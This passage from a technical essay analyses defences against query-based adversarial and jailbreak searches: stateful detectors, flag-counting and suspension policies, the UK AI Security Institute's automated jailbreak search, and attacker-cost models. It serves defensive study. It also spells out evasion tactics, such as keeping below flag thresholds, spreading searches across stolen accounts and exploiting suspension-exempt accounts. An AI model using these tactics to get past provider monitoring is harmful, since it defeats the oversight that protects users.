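For a sequence of ordinary small images, the values also average about −0.49, but they vary widely, with a standard deviation of 0.39. The attacker's values barely vary, and the detector learns to recognise this regularity. Given only 16 queries, it detected every HopSkipJump sequence and 99.4 per cent of those from another attack, Sign-Flip.

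*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, June 2026) also uses the classifier's confidence scores. The detector first groups similar queries, using fingerprints like Blacklight's but with looser settings, then checks how the scores in each group change over time. In an attack, each query depends on the answers to earlier ones, so the scores tend to drift. Stills from a surveillance camera may be just as similar, but their scores should go up and down without a pattern. The operator can run this check without showing users the scores.

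To tell drift from chance, Lee and colleagues use the Ljung–Box test, which computes

$$Q=n(n+2)\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\hat\rho_k^{\,2}}{n-k}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of scores, $m$ is the number of time lags examined, and $\hat\rho_k$ is the correlation between scores $k$ places apart. Suppose the seller sends 15 versions of the pistol picture and the pistol score falls steadily from 0.91 to 0.77. The correlation between neighbouring scores is 0.8, and with one lag $Q$ is 11.7. Scores without a pattern would produce a $Q$ that high less than once in a thousand times. For 15 camera stills with a correlation of 0.1, $Q$ is 0.18, and scores without a pattern would exceed that about two times in three. The detector reports an attack when the probability of getting such a high $Q$ from scores without a pattern is below 0.025.

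The detector needs at least 15 queries to raise an alarm, and in practice it took an average of 20 on small images and 45 on ImageNet photographs. That is a drawback against the newest attacks. Liu and colleagues' attack finished within 39 queries on half of its photographs, so it might often succeed before the detector raises an alarm.

### When attacks are rare

Lee and colleagues report an average false positive rate of 0.06 on ImageNet photographs, compared with 0.42 for Blacklight at its default settings. On small images, the rates were zero and 0.31. In this test, they define the rate as the share of flagged queries that were innocent, although elsewhere they use the usual definition, the share of innocent queries that were flagged. The distinction matters to an operator because attacks are rare, so most flagged queries can be innocent even when the detector flags only a small share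 of innocent queries.

Suppose a service receives 10,000 innocent sequences of queries and 10 attacks, and its detector catches every attack but also flags 6 per cent of innocent sequences. The share of alarms that are false is

$$\frac{10{,}000\times 0.06}{10{,}000\times 0.06+10}=\frac{600}{610}\approx 98\%.$$

A false-positive rate of 42 per cent would produce 4,200 false alarms, or 99.8 per cent of all alarms. Even at 0.1 per cent, half the alarms would be false. An operator who suspended every flagged account at the 6 per cent rate would shut out 60 honest users for each attacker.

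A separate experiment by Lee and colleagues comes closer to what the operator needs to know. They tested each detector on four kinds of query sequence, with 100 sequences of each kind and 50 queries per sequence. The table shows how many sequences each detector flagged on ImageNet photographs. "Retuned" means the researchers adjusted Blacklight's settings for the best overall accuracy.

| Sequence | Blacklight | Blacklight, retuned | Two-phase detector |
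|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 100 | 41 | 100 |
| Unrelated photographs | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy copies of one photograph | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Successive camera stills | 96 | 0 | 0 |

Blacklight could catch all the attacks or avoid all the false alarms, but not both. The 18 flagged sequences of unrelated photographs cannot be compared directly with the 0.37 per cent of ImageNet photographs that Blacklight flagged in its designers' own test, because that percentage is per query. At that rate, about 17 per cent of sequences of 50 queries would contain at least one flag. False positive rates are comparable only if they are measured in the same unit, whether queries, sequences or users.

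The two-phase detector made no mistakes here or in the same experiment on small images. Having no false alarms in 600 innocent sequences is still statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 0.5 per cent. At that rate, the service in the example would have 50 false alarms for its 10 attacks. A long run without false alarms seems unlikely, because at the second phase's threshold of 0.025, chance alone will flag about 2.5 per cent of the innocent groups that reach it.

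### Attackers who know about the detector

Chen, Carlini and Wagner tested their detector against attackers who adapted to it, and concluded that such attackers could weaken it but not defeat it. Li, Shan and colleagues tested Blacklight against an attacker who knew its main settings but not its secret random values, and still measured an attack success rate of zero.

In 2023, however, other researchers found that adaptive attackers could raise their success rate against several detectors from almost 0 to almost 100 per cent. In *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, a study for the computer-vision conference CVPR, Ali, Azad and colleagues (2026) examined newer detectors whose designers had claimed 100 per cent robustness and again found the claims overstated.

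It is less clear how much protection remains, because test results differ. Li, Zhang and colleagues repeated the 2023 attack and measured an average success rate of 78 per cent against Blacklight, 88 per cent against a similar detector called PIHA, and 4 per cent against their own detector. Lee and colleagues tried two versions of the attack on 20 ImageNet photographs. The two versions succeeded 35 and 55 per cent of the time against Blacklight, but neither succeeded within 50,000 queries against the first phase of Lee and colleagues' own detector. In both papers the new detector did best, as Blacklight had in its own paper, so results from people who didn't design the detector deserve more weight.

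Lee and colleagues report that the HopSkipJump version needed about 23,000 queries when it succeeded against Blacklight, while the ordinary attack needed 20,000 to 24,000 without any detector. Blacklight stopped many of the attempts but added hardly any queries to the successful ones. For the Boundary Attack, the number rose from 30,000–35,000 to about 41,000.

Ali and colleagues found that randomly cropping each picture and resizing it before processing reduces the attack success rate by up to 26.5 per cent. Cropping probably works in part like the noise discussed earlier. It may also remove the object the classifier is supposed to recognise, so an operator would have to check its effect on accuracy for ordinary images.

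None of these detectors can catch the search behind a transfer attack, because the attacker runs it on a substitute model. Li, Shan and colleagues also acknowledge that Blacklight isn't "future-proof", since it relies on current attacks sending queries that are near-copies of each other. A search that didn't need such queries would escape it.

### Innocent near-copies

Many people have ordinary reasons to send similar pictures. A seller may photograph one bicycle from six angles, or crop a rejected picture and upload it again. Two sellers may use the same manufacturer's photograph, so a detector that compares pictures across accounts could flag one seller because of the other. A hospital that sends a CT scan slice by slice sends hundreds of nearly identical pictures.

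Blacklight avoids some of this because quite small differences between images change its fingerprints. Li, Shan and colleagues collected photographs from Flickr under 20 search words, 80,000 for each. Blacklight flagged an average of 0.37 per cent, ranging from 0.03 per cent for "fly" to 1.01 per cent for "snail". A common type of fingerprint for finding altered copies of a picture flagged over 10 per cent. The researchers first removed exact duplicates, which a real service would also receive. But if the model always gives the same answer to the same image, the service could repeat its earlier reply to a duplicate without giving an attacker new information.

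Video is harder for Blacklight, which flagged 1.74 per cent of frames from videos of celebrities, again excluding exact duplicates. At ten frames a second, it would reject more than 600 frames an hour. A face-recognition system can probably skip a rejected frame, since the next one looks much the same, but an operator who suspended accounts after a flag would lock the customer out within seconds. The results for camera stills suggest that a fixed camera would trigger even more flags, because its background never changes.

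A customer's legitimate tests of a model can look just like an attack. For example, a customer might darken a photograph little by little to find out when the classifier stops recognising a pedestrian. The pictures would be nearly identical and the scores would fall steadily, so both phases of Lee and colleagues' detector could flag them. The innocent query sequences that Lee and colleagues used didn't include any tests of this kind. The operator could exempt customers who announce their tests, but an attacker might take over an exempt account.

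With language models, similarity between queries is probably an even weaker sign of an attack, because a whole class may ask a chatbot the same homework question and people routinely rephrase a request when the first answer disappoints them. Researchers have only begun to consider stateful detection against jailbreaks that improve from one attempt to the next. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) is one of the first evaluations. Its tests used the researchers' own implementation, so they don't establish how well a commercial provider's detector would work.

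The operator also has to store something from every query, including those from the great majority of users, who aren't attacking anything. Chen, Carlini and Wagner warn that storing queries for longer than necessary creates a privacy risk, which is one reason their detector stores encodings instead of pictures. The detector in *Mind the Gap* has an optional first filter that stores only 128 bytes per picture, a black-and-white outline of 32 by 32 points. Blacklight's hashes would reveal less to a thief than an outline would. But anyone who has both the store and the secret random values can check whether a particular photograph passed through the service, which could matter to a whistleblower or a medical patient. Emptying the store every day limits this risk but helps attackers who spread their queries over several days, because the detector can't compare new queries with deleted ones.

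A service that can't store queries needs a defence that doesn't rely on past ones. *Counter-Samples* (2025) proposes one that made an average of 74.7 per cent of attacks on ImageNet photographs fail, compared with 13 per cent without it, and reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures by 0.7 per cent. About a quarter of the attacks still succeeded, and without a record of earlier queries the operator can't connect the failed attempts.

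## Flagging and suspending accounts on language-model services

Similar queries are a weak sign of an attack on a language-model service, because ordinary users also send them. People rephrase their questions, and a company that summarises invoices may send the same long instructions thousands of times a day, each time with a different invoice at the end. According to OpenAI's *Your data*, OpenAI may store its processing of a prompt for up to 24 hours, which saves work when the same text arrives again. Providers therefore rely more on the content of each exchange. They flag exchanges that seem to break their rules and restrict accounts that collect too many flags.

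### From a flag to a suspension

A classifier, which is a separate model, first judges whether a request or an answer is dangerous. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, if an organisation's requests to GPT-5 repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue beyond a set time, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. Anthropic also uses account-wide thresholds to decide when to warn businesses that connect their own software to Claude, according to its *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, and repeated violations can lead to a ban.

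A homework app may have 100,000 pupils, only one of whom is looking for a jailbreak. OpenAI therefore recommends that businesses send a safety identifier with each request. This is a code that stands for one end user, such as a scrambled version of their email address. OpenAI can then block that pupil and leave the app running for the others. Repeated violations can still lead OpenAI to cut off the whole organisation, presumably because a dishonest business could make up a new identifier for every request.

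People review some of the flags. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, for models with strong hacking abilities, OpenAI restricts an individual end user only after human review and warnings, but a business that sends no identifiers may temporarily lose all access. In cases of possible violence, reviewers look at the context because automated systems may miss what the user intended. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* adds that a ban may extend to the person's other accounts and OpenAI tries to stop them from opening new ones.

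Providers can run other checks after the model has answered. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* lists "offline detection and threat disruption" alongside refusals and classifiers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) describes an investigation that ended with a ban on an account linked to Chinese law enforcement. The account's activity revealed a large covert influence campaign. Groups running such campaigns may use different companies' models for different parts of their work, so even a provider that connects all of a user's requests may see only part of an operation.

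### Why one exchange is not enough

A detector can be very accurate and still fail against someone who keeps trying. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) tested detectors on real conversations collected over ten months. A detector that retrained itself every week missed only 0.3 per cent of jailbreaks, compared with 4 per cent without retraining, while wrongly flagging 0.1 per cent of innocent requests. Suppose an attacker sends 300 variations of a forbidden request, and each has an independent 0.3 per cent chance of getting past the detector. The chance that at least one does is

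$$1-0.997^{300}\approx 59\%.$$

The same 300 variations would cause about 299 flags, so a provider that counted them could close the account long before the last variation was sent. Real variations are less independent than this, but the danger is similar. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of attackers who send hundreds of slightly different prompts in the hope that one will work.

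Some misuse may involve no single exchange that looks suspicious. For example, each request in an extortion campaign can resemble routine computer maintenance. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* mentions stolen accounts, which are hard to detect unless the provider can compare current activity with the account's normal activity. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) mentions attackers who coordinate across accounts or disguise a threat as ordinary research.

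*Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in February 2026, reports that an automated search succeeded against Anthropic's filter after about 660,000 queries costing $330, and against OpenAI's after about 800,000 costing $210. The search's only feedback was whether each query was blocked, and it ran on accounts exempt from suspension. The resulting jailbreaks also worked on harmful questions that the search had not used. Once an attacker has such a jailbreak, the filter may no longer flag its use, so the provider's best chance of stopping the attacker is to detect the search.

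AISI thinks better classifiers alone may not stop this type of attack. It recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across traffic, because the attack's search "incurs many flags" even though each exchange is hard to defend against on its own. The attack took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it with AISI's help. Anthropic and OpenAI have since developed countermeasures.

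The $330 in fees leaves out most of what an ordinary attacker might have to pay. If the filter flagged only one query in ten, 660,000 queries would produce 66,000 flags. If the provider suspended each account after ten flags, the attacker would need 6,600 accounts, which would cost $660 at 10 cents each or $132,000 at $20 each. A provider that compares accounts could also notice thousands of new ones collecting similar flags.

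### What a response gives away

A provider also has to decide how much to tell users when it flags or suspends their accounts. The more it explains, the more an attacker can learn from each attempt.

| Response | What an attacker learns | What an honest user learns |
|---|---|---|
| Error on the request | This wording failed | Something in this request caused the problem |
| Delay for extra checks | The request may have looked suspicious | Very little; the service seems slow |
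| Switch to a weaker model, with a notice | This wording triggered a safeguard | Why the answer may be worse |
| Suspension after many flags | Some of the earlier requests counted | The account is closed, perhaps without a clear reason |
| Silent restriction | Nothing, until the service seems worse | Nothing, until the service seems worse |

An immediate error helps an honest user rephrase a request, but it also gives an attacker the only information the institute's search needed. OpenAI sometimes delays an answer while it runs extra checks. If the request fails those checks, no text appears, so the attacker still learns the result, but later.

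OpenAI doesn't keep the prompts and answers of customers with zero-retention contracts, but it may return an error for a single suspicious request, even after the answer has begun to appear. It probably relies more on these errors because it has less stored data to search for patterns later. An attacker on such an account would therefore leave less evidence and find out sooner that a request looked suspicious.

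Warnings give honest users time to change their behaviour, but attackers can use that time too. At one query a second, an account could make 604,800 queries in seven days, about three quarters of the number the institute needed against OpenAI's filter. Ordinary rate limits may prevent such a high query rate, and OpenAI can block an end user sooner when it is confident of a violation. Even so, a warning period should be limited by the number of flagged queries as well as by days.

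Delaying a suspension hides which request caused it, as the random delay in Chen, Carlini and Wagner's image detector did. But the language model must still respond to the flagged request before the suspension. If it answers, it may give dangerous help, and if it refuses, the attacker learns that the request failed despite the delay.

SecurityBuzz's *Frontier AI Just Got a Kill Switch for Hackers* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 passes requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, if they seem to involve cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or copying Fable's abilities. The user sees a notice that Fable's safety measures flagged the message. Without this notice, an attacker would find it harder to tell whether a wording had worked, but a scientist testing Fable might unknowingly publish results that came from Opus.

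Silent restrictions also make mistakes harder to correct, because people can't appeal against a decision they don't know about. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Users Report Silent Account Restrictions With No Explanation* describes paying customers who found features limited without an email or explanation. These reports are unverified, and users can mistake a technical fault for a deliberate restriction. A reasonable compromise would be to tell users promptly which rule is involved and how to appeal, without revealing which message triggered the flag or how many flags lead to a ban.

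### Honest users who collect flags

Counting flags protects most honest users from a classifier's occasional mistakes. Suppose someone makes $n$ requests a month, the classifier wrongly flags a share $\alpha$ of them, and the mistakes are independent. The chance of at least $k$ false flags is approximately

$$1-\sum_{j=0}^{k-1} e^{-n\alpha}\,\frac{(n\alpha)^j}{j!}.$$

A user who sends 2,000 requests can expect two false flags if the false positive rate is 0.1 per cent. The chance of at least one is 86 per cent, so suspending accounts at the first flag would shut out most people who use the service this much. About 46 in a million such users would get ten or more false flags.

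Mistakes are not independent, however, because they fall mostly on people whose work resembles misuse. In the OpenAI forum thread *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter describes pasting in the CVs of candidates for jobs that involve testing security by attacking it. OpenAI closed the account for "Cyber Abuse" and rejected the appeal with what looked like a standard message. This is only the recruiter's account, but the mechanism is plausible. If the classifier wrongly flagged 5 per cent of such CVs, 300 of them would produce an average of 15 flags and a 93 per cent chance of at least ten, so a rule that suspended accounts after ten flags would very likely suspend this user wrongly.

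Security workers had similar problems with Fable 5, although theirs involved blocked requests rather than suspensions. Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* that Valentina Palmiotti, a researcher at IBM, complained that the model rejected even innocuous tasks such as reading a blog post. According to SecurityBuzz, an average of 5 per cent of sessions triggered the safeguards. That figure includes real attempts at misuse, but it doesn't show how often the safeguards interrupt someone who works on security all day.

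The US government forced Anthropic to suspend Fable in June 2026. The company later brought it back with an additional safeguard that it said would reject some "benign requests". Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) quotes Alex Stamos of the security company Corridor as saying that the government's restrictions had made the models harder to use for defence. OpenAI also acknowledges that its checks may occasionally flag legitimate security research.

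The table combines Anthropic's figures on bans and appeals from *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) with its earlier figures. No AI Lockout, a campaign for users who have lost their accounts, repeats the earlier appeal numbers.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

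Bans rose almost eightfold and successful appeals about 25-fold. The figures cover every kind of ban, including those for using Claude from an unsupported country, so we can't tell from them how many people Anthropic mistook for attackers. The 10.6 per cent figure can't be applied to all bans, because fewer than 4 per cent of banned users appealed, and people who feel wronged are probably more likely to appeal than spammers with many spare accounts. But some innocent people will not have appealed, and reviewers may have upheld some mistaken bans, so the true number of mistakes is probably higher than the 42,000 bans that were overturned.

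An appeal can also come too late or be impossible. OpenAI's cybersecurity restrictions normally last seven days, and users who need access sooner have to contact support. OpenAI currently has no way to unblock a safety identifier that it blocked by mistake. Employees in good standing can lose access to Anthropic's services because Anthropic has put their whole organisation on hold, although they can request a review.

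### Storing conversations

Monitoring across exchanges requires stored records, and OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. Banks, hospitals and law firms may be unable to accept this because of their duties to clients, so providers offer zero data retention to approved customers.

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began to keep all exchanges with its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for 30 days. It argued that a system that checks each exchange separately and then discards it can't detect misuse spread over many sessions and accounts. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers may read it, and Anthropic may keep it for longer than 30 days. A mistaken flag can therefore reduce an honest user's privacy even when it doesn't lead to a suspension.

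OpenAI responded in August with a system called Private Safety Processing, which Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted with Anthropic's rule. Automated checks look for patterns across a customer's exchanges, while the text stays in storage the customer controls or under encryption keys only the customer holds. OpenAI's staff see the category and severity of an alert but not the text. The company can restrict access based on these alerts, and a customer who appeals can choose to share the relevant conversations.

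Anthropic soon announced its own version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, developed with more than 100 customers. It lets customers keep the stored data in their own cloud accounts and sends alerts to their staff, without human review by Anthropic. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) attributed the change to complaints from businesses. Anthropic's *Covered Models* still lists 30-day retention as the default for every Fable and Mythos model up to version 5.2, released in November, so Willing's headline overstates the change. Eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention until the new system is ready.

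Alerting the customer helps if the attacker is a dishonest employee or someone using a stolen password, but not if the customer is the attacker. The large banks that helped design Anthropic's system are unlikely to search for jailbreaks, and Anthropic's live classifiers and enforcement still apply to customers with zero retention. However, storing customers' data separately probably makes it harder to compare them. If an attacker divided a search among stolen accounts at five companies, each company's data would contain only a fifth of the evidence. OpenAI could compare the alerts it receives from all five, but only if each part of the search were suspicious enough to trigger one.

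Zero retention also has exceptions. After notifying a customer in writing, OpenAI may keep that customer's flagged content and have people read it if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent a severe risk. It also keeps suspected images of child sexual abuse for manual review under every type of contract.

### A safe harbour for good-faith testers

Testing a safeguard involves much the same actions as attacking it. OpenAI's *Why did I receive a warning about my account* lists attempts to get round safety filters as grounds for a warning, and continued violations can lead to a permanent ban. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. An artist investigating whether Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted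 work lost several accounts. The suspended accounts were not refunded, a loss that can reach hundreds of dollars, and blocks on payment cards and email addresses made it hard to open new ones.

The threat of suspension also affects people who never lose an account. Researchers told Longpre and colleagues that they avoided sensitive subjects, delayed publication or shared findings only with friends. Some preferred to test Meta's Llama models, which they could run on their own computers without risking an account. We can't tell from these reports how common the problem was, because they came from informal discussions and left out people deterred from such research altogether. But they suggest that a strict policy can leave the most widely used models with fewer outside testers.

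Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue people who test its systems in good faith and follow its rules for reporting faults. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to penalise their accounts, offer an independent and timely review of research proposals, and restore accounts suspended by mistake. Testers would have to report vulnerabilities promptly, avoid harming users or reading other people's data, and usually keep details confidential for an agreed period, typically 90 days.

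The main difficulty is telling a tester from an attacker who claims to be one. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or non-profit organisations could approve testers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse by the testers they approve. This would also prevent companies from favouring friendly researchers, as long as the companies didn't choose only friendly organisations to approve testers. Alternatively, a company could keep control of access but publish its criteria and give reasons when it rejects an appeal. The legal promise carries less risk of misuse, because it protects only people who can later show that they followed the rules.

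OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to some model safety research after seeing the researchers' early draft, but they found the safe harbour's scope unclear. According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding third-party AI research*, none of the seven developers they surveyed offered comprehensive protection.

A separate attempt to change US law failed in October 2024, when the Copyright Office refused to exempt research on AI trustworthiness from the ban on circumventing digital locks (IPWatchdog, *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024). According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, the head of the office found that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their own platforms, not from the ban.

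In its refusal, the Copyright Office clarified that using jailbreak prompts, opening a new account after a ban and getting around rate limits don't by themselves violate the law against circumvention, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office*. Other laws may still apply, and the decision doesn't oblige companies to restore accounts.

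HackerOne (2026), which connects businesses with outside security testers, launched a voluntary safe harbour for AI research in January. Businesses that adopt it promise to take no legal action against good-faith testers, to exempt them from some restrictive terms of service and to support them if someone else sues. The legal part of the 2024 proposal has therefore made more progress than the technical part. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* noted that OpenAI and Anthropic generally kept tighter control over outside testing. OpenAI, for example, selected its own network of testers, some of whom might work as little as five to ten hours a year.

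Because the technical safe harbour exempted the UK institute's accounts from suspension, the institute could finish its search and give Anthropic and OpenAI the results before publishing them. But an attacker who took over an exempt account could run a similar search without having to replace suspended accounts. A provider can reduce this risk by exempting testers from automatic suspension but not from monitoring. If a tester's account suddenly produced thousands of flags, an employee could phone the tester to ask whether they were running an experiment.

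## Combining the measures for a given service

The UK AI Security Institute didn't have the parameters or confidence scores of the filters it attacked. Its search still cost only a few hundred dollars because the providers had exempted its accounts from suspension. Removing one measure can make the others much weaker, so an operator has to choose them together to suit the service.

### How the measures depend on one another

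Suppose our marketplace adds its defences one at a time. While the seller has the classifier's parameters, the marketplace receives only the finished picture, so a rate limit or a similarity detector can do almost nothing. Once the parameters are secret, the seller has to send queries, unless a public model is close enough to replace the classifier. Withholding the confidence scores then raises the number of queries needed from an average of 74, with the Square Attack, to about 180, with the best label-only attack. A rate limit can delay this search, and monitoring can look for signs of it across those queries.

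Query limits also help keep the model secret. Vassilev and colleagues point out that attackers often copy a model so that they can attack it with stronger methods. If the marketplace encrypts its classifier but answers unlimited queries, the seller may be able to train a good copy from the answers. The limit would have to be strict, because Papernot and colleagues built useful substitutes with 800 queries, which a seller limited to 60 an hour could make in about 13 hours.

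Rate limits and suspensions require accounts. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends using the same logged-in identity to apply rate limits, detect unusual behaviour and reconstruct incidents.

An operator can still examine the confidence scores it withholds from users. Many queries in a label-only search lie close to the decision boundary, where a weapon score is about 0.5. A long run of uploads that score between 0.45 and 0.55 should stand out, because a good classifier is confident about most ordinary photographs. The seller sees only "blocked" or "permitted" and can't tell how unusual the scores are. The OWASP AI Exchange lists a general rise in confidence over a series of inputs as another sign of a search. It advises comparing inputs over a longer period, not just consecutive ones, because attackers may mix unrelated requests with their probes.

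The operator then has to protect the stored scores too, since attackers may find them in logs, as MITRE's *Discover AI Model Outputs* warns.

Different companies may control different measures. If the marketplace rents its classifier, the supplier can hide the parameters and scores but sees all the sellers as one customer, so only the marketplace can count each seller's flags. The OWASP AI Exchange advises suppliers that can't practically apply a limit to delegate the task clearly to the customer and document this.

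### A worked example

HopSkipJump is no longer the fastest label-only attack, but Debenedetti and colleagues counted its flagged queries as well as its total, 953 out of 1,752. Suppose the marketplace returns only labels, allows each account 60 queries an hour and suspends an account after ten flags. An account then lasts for about

$$10\times\frac{1{,}752}{953}\approx 18\ \text{queries}.$$

The marketplace suspends each account long before it reaches the hourly limit. The whole search uses up about 96 accounts, which cost about $96 at $1 each.

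More generally, an attacker who wants to finish within $T$ hours needs roughly

$$n=\max\left(\frac{F}{k},\ \frac{Q}{rT}\right)$$

accounts. $F$ is the number of flagged queries, $k$ is the number of flags that leads to suspension, $Q$ is the total number of queries, and $r$ is the hourly limit for each account. Suspensions determine $F/k$, and the rate limit determines $Q/(rT)$. In this example, the rate limit makes a difference only if the seller wants to finish in under 18 minutes.

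The rate limit matters much more against an attacker who avoids flags. The redesigned version of HopSkipJump would cause about 610 flags but send 1.1 million unflagged queries. The attacker would need 61 accounts and could send 3,660 queries an hour across them, so the search would take at least 12 days. HopSkipJump can't avoid flags with fewer queries, because 93 per cent of its queries only test which side of the boundary a picture is on, and slightly more than half of those tests cause a flag.

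The marketplace therefore needs both measures. The ordinary attack would take one account and 29 hours without suspensions, and only the hourly limit keeps the redesigned attack from running as fast as the classifier can answer.

### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row of the table differs from the example in one part. The rows for other attacks are only roughly comparable with the rest, because the researchers measured the perturbations differently.

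| Change | Accounts used | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | $96 |
| An account costs 10 cents | 96 | $9.60 |
| An account costs $20 | 96 | $1,920 |
| Suspension after 5 flags | 191 | $191 |
| Suspension after 20 flags | 48 | $48 |
| Limit of 10 queries an hour | 96 | $96 |
| Liu and colleagues' label-only attack | 14 | $14 |
| The service returns scores (Square Attack) | 8 | $8 |
| The parameters leak | 1 | $1 |

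Cutting the hourly limit from 60 to 10 doesn't change the cost, because the seller could switch between the 96 accounts and still finish in about two hours.

A better attack lowers the cost by more than the marketplace can easily offset with any of its settings. Liu and colleagues' attack costs $14 on average, and about $3 for the easier half of the photographs. To bring the average back to $96, the marketplace would have to raise the cost of an account to about $7.

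Halving the number of flags allowed raises the attacker's cost as much as doubling the price of an account, but it harms honest users far more. If the marketplace counts flags month by month, lowering the limit from ten flags to five would raise wrongful suspensions among the heavy users described in the previous section from about 0.0046 per cent to about 5 per cent. Doubling the price would cost each honest user a one-time extra dollar.

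Counting flags by month also helps a patient attacker, who can stop at nine flags each month and keep the account. With ten accounts, the ordinary HopSkipJump search would cost $10 instead of $96 but take 11 months. Liu and colleagues' attack would take less than two months, so the marketplace should also look for accounts that repeatedly stop just below the threshold.

A similarity detector has a larger but less predictable effect. In one test described earlier, Blacklight flagged 95 per cent of HopSkipJump's queries. If the marketplace only counted these flags towards suspension, the search would use up about 167 accounts. If it refused to answer flagged queries, the ordinary attack would probably fail whatever an account cost. Attackers who adapted to Blacklight succeeded in 35 to 78 per cent of attempts, so the marketplace would still want accounts to be expensive.

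### Services that can't use every measure

If the marketplace uses a freely downloadable classifier without changing it, the seller can use a private copy to find a picture that fools it, and that picture will work on the first upload. Withholding scores or tightening the rate limit would only inconvenience honest sellers. The marketplace can still block pictures it knows fool the model. It can also check each upload for signs of tampering, which the OWASP AI Exchange says can catch transferred attacks too. But Vassilev and colleagues cite research showing that detecting adversarial inputs is about as hard as building a model that resists them.

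MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), the catalogue that includes the Proofpoint case, suggests combining several different models so that fooling one doesn't decide the result. This helps most if at least one of the models is secret and doesn't closely resemble a public model.

Some models are sealed inside a device the attacker owns. Debenedetti and colleagues note that label-only attacks also apply to models behind hardware protection, such as those in phones and self-driving systems. An attacker who buys a car camera that reads road signs can show it altered signs in a garage, and there is no account to suspend. The camera can't refuse pictures, because a moving car needs an answer for every frame. At 30 frames a second, it would process 1,752 pictures in less than a minute. The maker could have the camera report suspicious sequences, but the attacker could disconnect it.

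Sealing the device still keeps most attackers from computing gradients, although Vassilev and colleagues describe how researchers recovered simple neural networks by measuring electromagnetic signals. MITRE suggests running models in the cloud instead, but a car can't wait for a network connection before it brakes. MITRE also suggests combining independent sensors, which is more practical here. For example, a car could compare the camera's reading with the speed limit on its map.

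A rate limit can work on a device that makes few decisions. If a face-recognition lock allowed five failed attempts a day, HopSkipJump's 953 flagged queries would take 191 days. The lock would have to keep its count when it lost power, and an attacker who bought ten locks of the same model might finish in under three weeks.

MITRE acknowledges that query limits may not protect against attacks that need few requests. Even a limit of one page visit a day wouldn't protect an AI agent from a page with an instruction that works the first time. Keeping the model's parameters secret can still make such an attack less likely to succeed, as in the transfer tests on Claude Opus 4.

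If an adversarial input gets past these measures, the outcome depends on what the system can do. Vassilev and colleagues recommend designing systems on the assumption that a model will produce malicious output if attackers can reach it. For instance, an agent that reads web pages could be required to get its owner's approval for every payment. Verified accounts can also deter attackers who submit inputs themselves, because the operator can trace them, but they don't help against the anonymous author of a web page.

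If a medical tool must show its confidence scores, an attacker who takes over a doctor's account can use them to search for adversarial inputs faster, so controlling access matters more than usual. A clinic has a small number of known users, and the operator can investigate any who send far more pictures than normal. According to the OWASP AI Exchange, medical imaging can also have a natural rate limit. If a clinic's camera takes 30 pictures a day, a search of 74 queries would occupy it for more than two days. This protection disappears if users can upload files from elsewhere.

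Noisy scores could mislead a doctor, and a detector that automatically blocked similar pictures would interfere when a doctor sent several pictures of the same mole.

**A public service without log-in.** Suppose the marketplace lets visitors check whether a picture is acceptable before they open an account. The seller can search there without risking a $1 account. If the marketplace identifies visitors by internet address and a new address costs a tenth of a cent, the 96 suspensions cost the seller about ten cents. MITRE describes a related problem in which malware relays messages through an AI service's public web page and so avoids controls that depend on accounts or revocable keys.

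The marketplace could close the checking page. A service that has to stay open can keep its parameters and scores secret and use a detector that compares queries across all visitors, because none of these measures requires identifying visitors. Strict limits on each address mostly hurt people who share an address.

| Case | Measures that still help | Measures that mostly burden users |
|---|---|---|
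| Openly released model | Checks on single inputs, blocking known adversarial inputs, an additional secret model | Withheld scores, low rate limits |
| Model sealed in a device | Secret parameters, withheld scores, a built-in limit where the device makes few decisions | Compulsory log-in, constant reporting to the maker |
| Attack that works at the first try | Secret parameters to some extent, verified accounts, restrictions on what the system can do | Tight rate limits |
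| Medical tool that shows confidence | Secret parameters, log-in, alerts about unusual volume | Noisy scores, automatic blocking of similar pictures |
| Public service without log-in | Secret parameters, withheld scores, detection across all visitors | Strict limits on each internet address |

### Official guidance and the law

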